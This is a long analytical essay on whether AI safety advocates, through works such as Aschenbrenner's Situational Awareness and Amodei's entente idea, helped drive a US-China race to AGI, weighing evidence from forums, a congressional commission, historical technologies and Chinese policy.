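Aschenbrenner had sketched much the same coalition. He wanted close allies to build superintelligence together, as Britain and the United States had secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including dictatorships, would get the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects. But Aschenbrenner was willing to leave China's government alone if it accepted limits on AI, while Amodei tied the benefits to support for democracy, which the Communist Party would find harder to accept. Amodei also presented his strategy as his best guess, and it did not require the government to absorb companies like his.

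Mateusz, who compared the two essays for the think tank Convergence Analysis, separates the case for racing into four claims. The first is that AI could give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough to achieve "complete world domination". The second is that it would be good for the United States to be the one to have it. The third is that the United States could get it soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The fourth is that trying would still be the best policy after rivals had reacted. People who argue for a race usually defend the fourth claim and take the others for granted.

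Mateusz doubts the third claim most. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to install the governments it wanted. These cases weaken Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example, because using better technology to destroy an army in days is much easier than deciding how the defeated country will be governed. If AI gave the United States a large advantage that fell short of domination, it and China could end up in a stand-off like the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons.

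The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the entente more directly in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His main objection, in a passage that Mateusz quotes, was that an AI race would be a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control the winning AI, both sides lose. When Amodei recommended the entente again in a later essay on AI's risks, the magazine Current Affairs criticised him for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies.

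### Futerman's reply

Gideon Futerman, a researcher on existential risk, had already given the most developed answer to Aschenbrenner in July 2024. He argued that Aschenbrenner was making the dangerous world he forecast more likely, rather than merely describing it, by presenting superintelligence as a matter of national survival.

Futerman relied on securitisation theory, which holds that no issue is a security issue by nature. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, usually their state, and asks for measures that normal politics would not allow. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, those measures become legitimate. Futerman imagined a coal plant near a border whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. But if the first country fired a missile that killed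 five people, bombing the launch site would become a serious option, even though the missile killed fewer people than the smoke does each year.

He then applied the work of Nathan Sears, whose 2023 doctoral thesis examined ten issues that could be seen as threats to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer. Two ways of talking about security competed in these cases. People who wanted to protect humanity asked states to restrain themselves, cooperate and accept limits on their sovereignty, while those who wanted to protect the nation asked for military strength and deterrence. Sears found that the arguments for protecting the nation had won where the great powers failed to deal with the common danger. After the Second World War, for example, governments discussed putting atomic energy under international control, but came to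 fear losing an arms race more than they feared the weapons. The arguments for protecting humanity prevailed, at least in part, in the cases of the ozone hole, biological weapons and nuclear proliferation.

Futerman placed *Situational Awareness* firmly on the national side. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to AGI's danger to humanity, while three referred to a race with China. People who want to protect humanity from superintelligence usually describe the technology itself as the threat, but Futerman argued that Aschenbrenner saw China as the threat.

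Futerman expected this framing to rule out the measures he thought most promising, such as a moratorium or a single international project. He also doubted that the United States would ever use a lead to slow down, since the Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb programme had failed. After mobilising the country by treating AI supremacy as a condition of survival, he argued, Washington would have to abandon that view to use its lead for safety.

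The essay claimed that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. If so, a country that saw its rival about to build it would have a reason to attack first. The United States could avoid this risk only by finishing before China noticed, which Futerman thought unlikely for such a large project. If China did fail to notice, there would be little reason to race it. He thought the same danger might push states towards an agreement, because neither side could be sure of winning and neither yet had the technology. By contrast, the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed partly because the United States already had the bomb.

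Futerman also questioned the timetable. If AGI would cost as much as Aschenbrenner said, perhaps nobody could build it soon without a state-run emergency programme. In that case the government project would be the cause of AGI's early arrival rather than a response to it. Futerman complained that Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause almost without argument, although such costs might make a pause easier to agree on.

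One reader objected that Futerman's argument was partly true by definition, since Sears counts a case as a failure only if states do too little about the danger. Futerman admitted that he had worded this badly and that the definition was slippery, but maintained that the real question was whether the national framing causes the failures. Sears's cases do not settle this, because they differ in more than framing. States may simply cooperate more readily when they have little to gain by competing, and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, unlike the atomic bomb, gave no country a military advantage.

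The same reader asked what options remained if neither a pause nor cooperation between the great powers was likely. Donald Trump looked likely to return to office, and his running mate, JD Vance, seemed to think that AI safety was about "wokeness". The reader favoured approaching national security officials, who might have influence with Republicans, and expected this to lead more or less inevitably to an AI Manhattan Project. Futerman preferred ordinary regulation and testing, which do not depend on declaring an emergency. The reader did not particularly want a race, but the exchange shows how someone worried about AI could come to accept one because no other option seemed feasible.

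### Whether anyone can test the claim

Aschenbrenner and Futerman both thought a race was likely if officials came to share Aschenbrenner's outlook, but they disagreed about what would cause it, so a race by itself would not show who was right. Aschenbrenner expected startling advances and frightening demonstrations, such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons, to alarm Washington around 2026 or 2027. If officials launch a crash programme only after such events and cite them as the reason, the essay will have mattered little. If they launch it earlier and use his arguments, Futerman's charge will be much stronger. Aschenbrenner's date for the government project has not yet come.

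There is some evidence that the essay changed minds within the community, but it comes from two forum users, neither of whom controlled a budget or ran a ministry. One reader of Futerman's reply wrote that *Situational Awareness* had moved them strongly towards national security as the most promising route, and that the reply had left them "a little chastened". Another agreed with much of the essay and was planning around it, but thought Aschenbrenner had written it to make its prediction come true. This reader noticed a burst of praise on publication day and believed that people had coordinated it behind the scenes.

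The effect on China is even harder to observe. The commentator Richard Hanania read the essay with great interest and thought some of its security advice was plainly sensible, but in the title of his piece, *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, he raised the worry that it might spur China to compete. Confirming this would require knowing whether Chinese leaders read such essays and changed their plans as a result. Still, publishing an argument for beating China before it takes AI seriously seems to risk alerting it.

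### The commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report in November 2024. Its first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners stressed partnerships between government and business, but gave no specific investment plan.

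Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about AI and geopolitics, examined the commission's evidence the same day. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely found nothing to support this in the report's 793 pages and 344 endnotes. The commissioners mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommended the race. Their report showed that China wanted to lead the world in AI, an aim it had announced in 2017, but not that it was trying to build AGI.

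He also found basic mistakes. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a model when it is a company. It defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system could meet the first half of that definition but not the second, so it is unclear what the programme would have to build. Lovely compared the report to the false alarm over Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

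One reader thought Lovely's criticism was important but badly argued. The reader said that the technical mistakes did not make the commissioners wrong about AGI, and that a public plan from 2017 was weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. Lovely replied that a commission whose main proposal was a military race should have had someone check the draft. He added that its failure to find any evidence that China was racing was itself a fairly convincing sign that China was not. The strength of that argument depends on how hard the commissioners looked, and their mistakes suggest that they did not look very hard. Lovely showed that they had not supported their claim that China was racing, but not that the claim was false, and he said he could not rule it out.

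The commission can only advise. Its proposal for the programme did not become law, and there is no sign that Congress has created or funded it. The idea still continued to circulate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy report, called for immediate investment in security because chips and other infrastructure take years to redesign and build. It warned that the United States might otherwise enter a late race with hardware and software that China had already compromised. If advocates did persuade Washington to race, the result so far has been a recommendation and further planning by people outside government.

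### Guilt, denial and the claim that it made no difference

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where members of the AI safety community often discuss policy, wrote of crying all day over the commission's report. "And we contributed to this," the commenter added, pointing out that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay. The commenter thought the community's contribution began before the essay, which Aschenbrenner would probably never have written without the community's ideas and the mentors he found there. The commenter also called the community careless and "self aggrandizing".

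Others rejected the blame. One commenter could not see what they might have done to prevent the recommendation. Another agreed that the community had shaped Aschenbrenner, but did not think this made the whole community responsible for his chapter on China. His mentors had presumably not hoped for an arms race. This commenter pointed out that nuclear weapons would not exist without the physicists of the 1930s, but doubted that better ethical norms among them would have prevented the bomb.

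That last remark suggests a broader defence, that silence would have changed nothing because the power of AI was becoming obvious. Aschenbrenner himself makes the fullest version of this argument. He recalls that in late February 2020 almost nobody in authority took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. He expected AI to follow the same course, with visible progress convincing scientists and executives, and then officials, without a campaign.

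Aschenbrenner's own history of the bomb complicates this. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the US government set up a committee that achieved little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full effort began only in December. This suggests that a famous letter could not move the government until the evidence was stronger, but Aschenbrenner also writes that the government acted once most scientists believed a bomb was close. If officials wait for experts to agree, what the experts choose to tell them is part of why they act. Covid was different because people could see the hospitals filling up, whereas a new AI model can look like a weapon, a product or a danger to everyone, depending on who explains it.

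The argument that states would have noticed anyway is therefore stronger for AI in general than for the idea of a race to AGI. States could hardly have overlooked a technology on which companies were spending so much, but they could have noticed it without concluding that whoever built AGI first would dominate the rest.

### What connects the community to the recommendation

Aschenbrenner's links to the community are well documented. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) mentions his roots in effective altruism. In his acknowledgements, Aschenbrenner thanks Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, among many others for "formative discussions". His interests also included an investment firm by July 2024. The people he thanked for discussions did not necessarily agree with what he later wrote, and the acknowledgements do not show who, if anyone, approved of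 the chapter on China.

Ivanka Trump also shared the essay on social media. One forum reader thought this might matter more than the commission's report, because her father's politics depend so much on personal loyalty. But her post shows only that she had come across the essay, and none of this connects it to the commissioners.

A forum reader searched the commission's list of witnesses for people who might belong to the community and found one organisation close to it, CSET, which had supplied two testimonies. After a quick skim, the reader thought the testimonies leaned vaguely towards a race but found no statement that clearly encouraged one. This was the most direct check anyone in the threads made, but the reader warned that a skim could miss a lot, and witnesses are not the only people who influence a commission. Showing that the community persuaded the commissioners would still require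 a draft, a briefing or a commissioner's account.

The commissioners had plenty of other sources for the idea of a race. Mateusz found that in 2020 the House Armed Services Committee had recommended winning an AI race with China. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the Senate that regulation could slow American industry and let China move ahead. By Mateusz's account, more people began to treat the race as a contest for control of the future in 2024, and he says Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's essays did the most to spread this idea. The commission used the same Manhattan Project comparison and the same goal of AGI, so some influence is plausible, but the comparison is famous enough that others could have thought of it independently.

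Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that he had heard rumours that a substantial share of the community's own policy staff had held hawkish views for years, and that several leading figures broadly agreed with *Situational Awareness* on China. He thought the rumours had about an even chance of being true, told readers to take them "with a double-dose of salt", and asked the people concerned to clarify their positions. He guessed that many policy staff would have supported something like the commission's proposal, or at least would not have resisted it much. These rumours do not establish what anyone believed or told the government.

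Tegmark writes that the RAND Corporation, whose emerging technology work Open Philanthropy funded, also used the term "entente", and that others privately preferred "hegemony" or "crush China". He opposed the strategy, so he had reason to quote its harshest names. But if RAND did adopt the entente strategy, at least one institution that the community funded favoured an American-led coalition that would race ahead of China. This would not show that the funding was the reason, since RAND had worked with the American military for decades before the grants.

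### Whether Washington changes those who enter it

Some members of the community thought they knew why policy staff might be more hawkish than everyone else. One participant in the forum thread had the impression that most of these staff had adopted their views on China after spending time in Washington, where seeming friendly to China is heavily penalized. It is especially hard to tell officials both that AI will be enormously powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China to it. Advocates who want officials to listen may therefore keep saying that AI will be powerful but stop saying that there is no hurry. The participant was not sure of this explanation, and thought there were some respectable arguments for beating China, although most of them assume that AI will be fairly easy to control.

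A reader of the AI policy writer Anton Leicht saw a precedent in the American debate over banning nuclear tests in the 1950s. The reader quoted a historical account of scientists who favoured a ban for moral reasons but found they had to "uphold, rather than question, the nuclear deterrent" to influence policy. Even then, the physicist Edward Teller tied nuclear weapons more closely to national security, and equally qualified scientists disputed whether a ban would work. This weakened both the ban and the public's trust in scientists as neutral experts.

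The comparison suggests that advocates can lose ground first by accepting the security establishment's assumptions, and again when they face rival experts who share those assumptions but want the opposite policy. The scientists still had a partial success in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests except underground. An advocate today could reasonably accept some talk of competition in exchange for a limited agreement, but this would be a bad bargain if the main danger was the assumption that America must win.

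Some policy staff may also have held their views on China before they came to Washington. One forum participant remembered "we need to beat China" as the community's mainstream position just before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and thought opinion on the forum had since moved away from it. The participant quoted an essay by the popular rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who called China the biggest problem with slowing AI through American regulation and asked whether readers would rather see OpenAI, Facebook or China reach superintelligence first. The participant suggested that an ordinary policy adviser who read it could well come to the same position as the commission. Someone else replied that their own experience of the community had been different. If the first account is right, some staff may have kept their views after others in the community had changed their minds.

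## 2025: Would governments have militarised AI anyway?

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after Donald Trump returned to office, Ben Landau-Taylor published the essay in which he recalled asking the rationalists whether their warnings would speed AI up. Most of his evidence concerned companies, but he also predicted that if the AI safety community convinced the US government that superintelligence was possible and supremely powerful, the government would set out to build it, most likely through the military. The usual defence of the community is that governments would have militarised AI anyway.

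### Landau-Taylor's argument

Landau-Taylor spread his argument across a long essay, but it comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Advocates are persuading the US government that advanced AI is achievable, supremely powerful and too dangerous to leave to private companies.
2. Every time in the past hundred years that the government has become convinced of a powerful new technology's importance, it has driven research and development for military purposes.
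3. Regulation will therefore not stop AI research. It will move the research from companies to the government, probably to the military, and probably with the same researchers.

He thought the community had already made this mistake with the companies. He expected Berkeley's rationalists to join military laboratories next, "mouthing platitudes about 'safety'" as he thought they had at the commercial ones.

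The first premise holds only if officials believe the part of the message about power and either ignore the part about danger or take it as a reason to seize control. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, thought that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence were likely to dismiss it as science fiction. If they did, the warnings would neither restrain the government nor motivate it to pursue the technology.

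The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and Landau-Taylor names no cases to support "every time". Even if the premise is true, the conclusion follows only if states have historically taken over research on powerful technologies as well as sought military uses for them. A government can pay for military work on a technology while leaving most research to companies and regulating what they sell, as the United States does with aircraft. Martha Lane Fox, a British technology entrepreneur whose essay is among those covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, chose aviation as her example of an industry in which innovation and safety are inseparable.

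### The replies on LessWrong

Landau-Taylor was a member of LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, from 2012 to about 2016, and its members discussed his essay at length. The member who posted it there disagreed strongly with many parts but could not easily recall a better account by an outsider.

Most of the objections concerned delay. Landau-Taylor had argued that "buying time" was pointless because American institutions were declining, so the government of 2035 would probably handle AI worse than the government of 2025. Commenters replied that he had misunderstood why people wanted delay. Most, they said, wanted time for technical research on controlling AI, which accumulates even while institutions decay. This is a good answer to his case against delay, but it doesn't answer his prediction that the government will militarise AI, because a military programme would use up the time researchers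 hoped for.

Another commenter thought he had exaggerated how many policy organisations wanted to slow AI down at all. The commenter said they usually wanted transparency from developers, more money for safety research, groundwork for international agreements and slower AI development in China. The last aim makes this a weaker defence than the commenter may have intended, because slowing China is a competitive goal, and critics had already based the *instrument* charge against the chip export controls on it.

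Only a few replies addressed the prediction itself. One commenter wished the community had tried an audience other than Silicon Valley ten years earlier, and thought military officials might have been a better one because they are used to thinking about adversaries and have no culture of "move fast and break things". When asked why military officials wouldn't simply invest in more powerful AI, the commenter replied that it wasn't obvious whether they would be cautious.

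Another commenter used spending figures to argue that a worried government could speed up safety work far more than AI in general. The commenter estimated that $0.1 billion was being spent on safety and $200 billion on AI capabilities, and thought the latter had little room to grow because it already rivalled the military budget. On these figures, another $10 billion would multiply safety spending about a hundredfold but add only 5% to capabilities spending. The premise about room to grow has not held up, since Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Still, that growth came from companies, which gives some support to the commenter's view that public money would matter more for safety. The calculation also leaves out what a government can do without spending much, such as impose secrecy,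 waive rules or order laboratories to merge.

One participant wrote that Landau-Taylor's warning was nothing new, because fear of military uses had mostly kept the community away from government until two or three years before. That may be true of many members, but the community's largest funder had been paying for a national security think tank since 2019.

### What happened with earlier technologies

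Nuclear weapons fit Landau-Taylor's argument best. Scientists warned the government about a dangerous new technology, and the government built it in secret under Army control. The scientists' later campaign also supports his argument. After the war, many of the same physicists lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large say over atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The physicists got the institution they wanted, but it went on to produce most of a stockpile that reached about 31,000 warheads in the 1960s. The strongest rival explanation for the bomb is the war. Britain had concluded independently that a bomb was possible, and the United States was fighting, or about to fight, countries that might build one.

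Computing also began with military money. Officials funded it because computers could solve problems they had, and no advocates had to frighten them into it. The Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, because it wanted faster calculations for aiming artillery. The Air Force and the space programme bought most of the early integrated circuits. But companies took over most of the research within a few decades.

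The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, funded much of the field of AI from the 1960s. In 1983 it began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme of about $1 billion over a decade that included work on self-driving military vehicles and an automated assistant for fighter pilots. One of its justifications was a Japanese government project to build intelligent computers. The United States had therefore militarised AI, partly in the name of a race with an Asian rival, long before there was an AI safety community. This is strong evidence against the view that the advocates introduced the Pentagon to AI.

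The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 drove American space policy. President Eisenhower's science advisers favoured a civilian agency, and Congress created NASA the following year, while the military and the intelligence agencies ran their own spy satellite programme. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. Verity Harding, formerly DeepMind's head of policy, uses this history in an essay in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy. According to Computer Weekly, she argues that diplomacy can turn a dangerous rivalry into a framework of rules, and that calling AI an arms race is "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The treaty is a fair counterexample to the idea that military competition always runs unchecked. But the two governments signed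 it after a decade of heavy spending, and neither had much use for a bomb in orbit because missiles could already reach the other side.

Scientists helped both to start and to end the American biological weapons programme. In 1942 a committee of scientists advised the War Department that germ warfare was feasible and that the country should prepare for it, and a secret programme followed. The biologist Matthew Meselson later argued to officials that the United States did not need such weapons and would be foolish to pioneer something that poorer countries could copy. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and an international ban followed in 1972. A sceptic could argue that Nixon might have done so without Meselson, since a country with thousands of nuclear warheads gave up little. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly enlarged its own programme, after the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov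 and others persuaded its leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons.

Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, is the clearest exception to "every time". In 1974 leading American biologists publicly asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines for the research it funded. The United States did not respond with a secret weapons programme, and companies developed most of the products. The new treaty on biological weapons and the large commercial promise of drugs made by bacteria, such as insulin, probably helped. The organisers had also left biological warfare off the agenda and talked about laboratory accidents.

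These cases are too few and too different from one another to establish a general rule. They support a weaker version of the second premise, that the US government looks for military uses in almost every technology it considers powerful, but only the atomic bomb comes close to supporting the claim that it then takes the research away from everyone else. The cases also suggest that the kind of warning a government hears matters. The physicists of 1939 and Ovchinnikov in Moscow each named an enemy who might develop weapons first, and both governments built weapons. The biologists at Asilomar described a hazard that came from the work itself, and the government wrote safety rules. People in the AI safety community have given both kinds of warning, sometimes in the same document.

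### The companies and the Pentagon

The usual rival explanation for the AI race is that companies and defence officials mainly drove it. Transformer has published the fullest popular version, based on an April 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is a party to this dispute. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. Transformer's editor co-wrote the paper, and Ó hÉigeartaigh spent years running a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. All of them might prefer to find industry responsible.

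Their chronology is easy to check, however, and begins before most of the advocates' work with governments. After China published its 2017 AI plan, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said in a sponsored magazine article that the coming contest was at least as important as the space race. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

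Critics with no ties to the AI safety community noticed the same thing at the time. The AI Now Institute, a research group that mostly studies the power of technology companies, warned in 2019 that talk of an AI arms race was spreading. It later wrote in *US-China AI Race* that the loudest voices at that time came mainly from the technology industry and the American defence establishment. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, treated a race as already established in practice. CSET opened the same year, so it can't have started the talk of a race, although it may have made that talk more precise.

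The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI also rose, from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. Transformer connects the rise to lobbying by Palantir and Scale AI, two companies that sell AI to the military. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States, and in 2022 his company won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million. This does not prove that the companies caused the increase. But the advocates' most prominent work is an unlikely cause, because officials sent Congress the 2024 request in March 2023, before the statement on extinction and more than a year before Aschenbrenner's essay. The AI request for 2024 was also only about 0.2% of the whole defence budget request, and the rise fell far short of the fivefold one that the National Security Commission on AI had recommended. The increase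 looks more like a large bureaucracy gradually adopting a new tool than a government acting on a new belief that AI will decide the future.

Companies also used the race with China to argue against regulation. In a 2023 Senate hearing, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the industry's leading trade group warned that excessive rules would give an advantage to "authoritarian nations". When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety tests for powerful models, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI plan and invoked it for every item, including looser copyright rules. The advocates may bear some responsibility through *backlash*, since companies would have had less reason to invoke China if nobody had been proposing safety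 laws. But Zuckerberg had used the argument against privacy rules in 2018, and the industry would presumably have found it just as useful against any other regulation.

### Where the two explanations overlap

The companies' influence is hard to separate from the community's. Transformer cites a report in The New Yorker that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The approach came from a company with a commercial aim, but OpenAI's founders had drawn on the rationalists' ideas, and Open Philanthropy made its grant to the company that same year. The episode could count as industry lobbying or as support for Landau-Taylor's first premise.

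Anthropic presents the same difficulty. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace founded it, and Transformer reports that its chief executive, Amodei, credited his "entente strategy" to a draft from RAND. The idea therefore passed from a think tank the community funded to a company with close ties to that community before it reached a wide readership.

Transformer is candid about this, considering who funds it. Its article names CSET, RAND and their funder among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. It says that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, officials increasingly believed that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. These three ideas had circulated for years among people worried about superintelligence, and did not come from the Pentagon's budget office or Facebook. In The Cairo Review, Paul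 Triolo, a critic of the export controls, similarly describes a policy in which Washington helped American companies pursue AGI while slowing China down.

The evidence so far suggests that industry and the defence establishment could have produced a race with China, and a growing military interest in AI, without help from the AI safety community. The community and companies that grew up around it seem to have contributed much more to the belief that the race ends when someone reaches AGI.

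### What China wanted from AI

If China had been racing to AGI, the advocates' influence would matter less, because the United States would have faced a real competitor whatever anyone said in Washington. Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that China was racing. In his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that people associated with the United States have built and promoted almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly describes the existing AGI race as one among mostly American companies.

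The Chinese government's plans support his view, at least on paper. Its AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the most comprehensive blueprint for the country's AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, most urgently to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. The national plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are not things a country can win. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean something closer to "general-purpose AI".

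Official language can hide intentions, so the Chinese government's actions are better evidence. According to Transformer, the government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's AI computing power in one place, which a state programme to build AGI by American methods would require. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt those methods. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, thinks true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Kyle Chan, a specialist on China at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies were running several AI races, including one to make models more efficient. He acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talked about AGI.

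China's lower spending on AI shows that it was not keeping up in an American-style race, but is much weaker evidence of whether its leaders wanted to. Brookings notes that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. This could mean that Chinese companies are less interested in AGI, but Brookings also says that American chip controls and a shortage of capital hold the Chinese laboratories back. A country that couldn't buy enough chips to race would have a good reason to say that it preferred efficiency.

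China's position may also be changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 press report that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence, though they still concluded a year later that the country did not appear bent on racing to it. They worry that China may feel compelled to join a race if Americans keep insisting that one is under way. Harding's "self-fulfilling prophecy" would then have come true, and those who spread the AGI version of the story, in the community or in the companies, would have helped to create the rival they described. So far there is little sign of this.

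### What changed in January 2025

Several of the Biden officials who wrote the chip controls had come from organisations that the AI safety community funded. Their departure in January 2025 offers a partial test of whether the race framing had depended on them. If it had, it should have weakened after they left.

In his farewell address, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI, and President Trump adopted the same goal within days. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China at a hearing that May. In July the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" in the title. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes the plan's statement that it is "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. The administration promised to remove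 regulations, discourage states from passing their own, speed up the building of data centres and buy more AI for the government, especially for the Defense Department.

The people behind this policy had different connections. According to Transformer, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had invested in Palantir and several AI companies. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, came from Scale AI. Some of them rejected the community's central belief. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software, so selling chips abroad would help achieve it.

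The new rationale also suited the companies. Phenomenal World (2025) argued that American technology firms had reached the limit of what they could earn behind export restrictions and were looking for markets abroad. By September 2025, industry leaders and politicians were openly disagreeing about how to win the AI race with China. At an event described in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", while the head of the chipmaker AMD wanted to spread American technology around the world. Cruz put beating China ahead of regulation.

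A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* said the race was mostly a rationalisation that Americans add to their policies afterwards, because they do well when they have a competitor. If so, both sides of the backfire dispute may be overestimating how much the race framing influenced policy, since officials who wanted to buy AI for the military or help American exporters would have done so under another slogan.

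The test is still weak, because a widely accepted belief can outlast the people who spread it. By the time the Biden officials left, they and others had been telling reporters, allies and Congress for years that AI was a contest with China. Two Axios journalists recalled that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to that subject. The idea's survival after those officials left is therefore weak evidence of where it came from. A better test would have been to remove them in 2020.

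The community's influence did not disappear with them. Anthropic kept lobbying, and CSET and RAND kept publishing. Some of the new appointees had their own reasons to talk about AGI. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who had claimed in 2024 that China was "racing towards AGI", became an under secretary of state. Transformer describes him as an adviser to the head of Palantir. DeepSeek also released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration, which would have alarmed any administration. Sacks cited the model as proof that the race was very close and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety.

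Many officials under Biden saw AGI as the finishing line in a race with China. Under Trump, some of the most powerful officials still saw a race with China but no longer treated AGI as its goal. One would expect this if the rivalry had its own roots in industry, defence and American politics, while the idea of a decisive race to AGI depended more on particular people. The change also undermines the simplest version of Landau-Taylor's argument. In 2025 the US government stepped up military buying of AI while influential officials denied that superintelligence was near, so it did not need the advocates to persuade it to do so. His prediction that a persuaded government would take over the research remained untested, because the Action Plan left the research with the companies.

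The framing still did damage, whoever was responsible. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said there that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. The literature review by He and Heeks on the idea of an "AI cold war" reports a similar worry among critics, that the language itself reinforces militarisation.

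### How much difference could advocacy have made?

Whether states "would have done it anyway" is a question of degree. Suppose the United States had a 90% chance of launching a large competitive AI programme without advocacy and a 95% chance with it. In 100 versions of history with advocacy, the programme would happen in 95, and in 90 of those it would have happened regardless. Advocacy accounts for the other 5 of the 95, or about 5% of the outcome. If the chance was only 50% without advocacy and 90% with it, advocacy would account for 40 cases out of 90, or about 44%. In general, if *p* is the chance with advocacy and *q* the chance without it, advocacy's share of the outcome is (*p* − *q*) / *p*.

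These numbers are invented, and the dispute is largely about which pair is closer to the truth. The first pair seems more reasonable for military use of AI in general, because the Pentagon had been funding the field for decades, companies were lobbying it to buy more, and China had announced its ambitions in 2017. Something like the second pair is easier to defend for a crash programme to build AGI before China does, since few people outside the community and the leading laboratories were thinking about such a race before 2022. No such programme had begun by the end of 2025, so for that outcome the formula measures only a risk.

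Advocates could have done serious harm even if they made a state-run race only slightly more likely. If such a race added 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, raising the chance of the race from 90% to 95% would increase that risk by half a percentage point, and raising it from 50% to 90% would increase it by four points. People who think the catastrophe would be human extinction could not dismiss even half a point, though they would have to weigh it against whatever risk the advocates' work removed.

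The formula also assumes that advocacy never prevents a programme. This may be wrong, since some advocates worked to calm American fears about China. Suppose that in the second example they talked officials out of a programme in 10 of the 50 histories where it would have happened. For the total still to be 90, other advocacy must have caused a programme in all 50 of the other histories. Those 50 are 56% of the programmes that occurred. The net effect is still 40 points, but it now combines 50 points of harm with 10 points of good. Treating "the community's influence" as a single quantity can hide this, because the people who calmed officials were often not the people who alarmed them.

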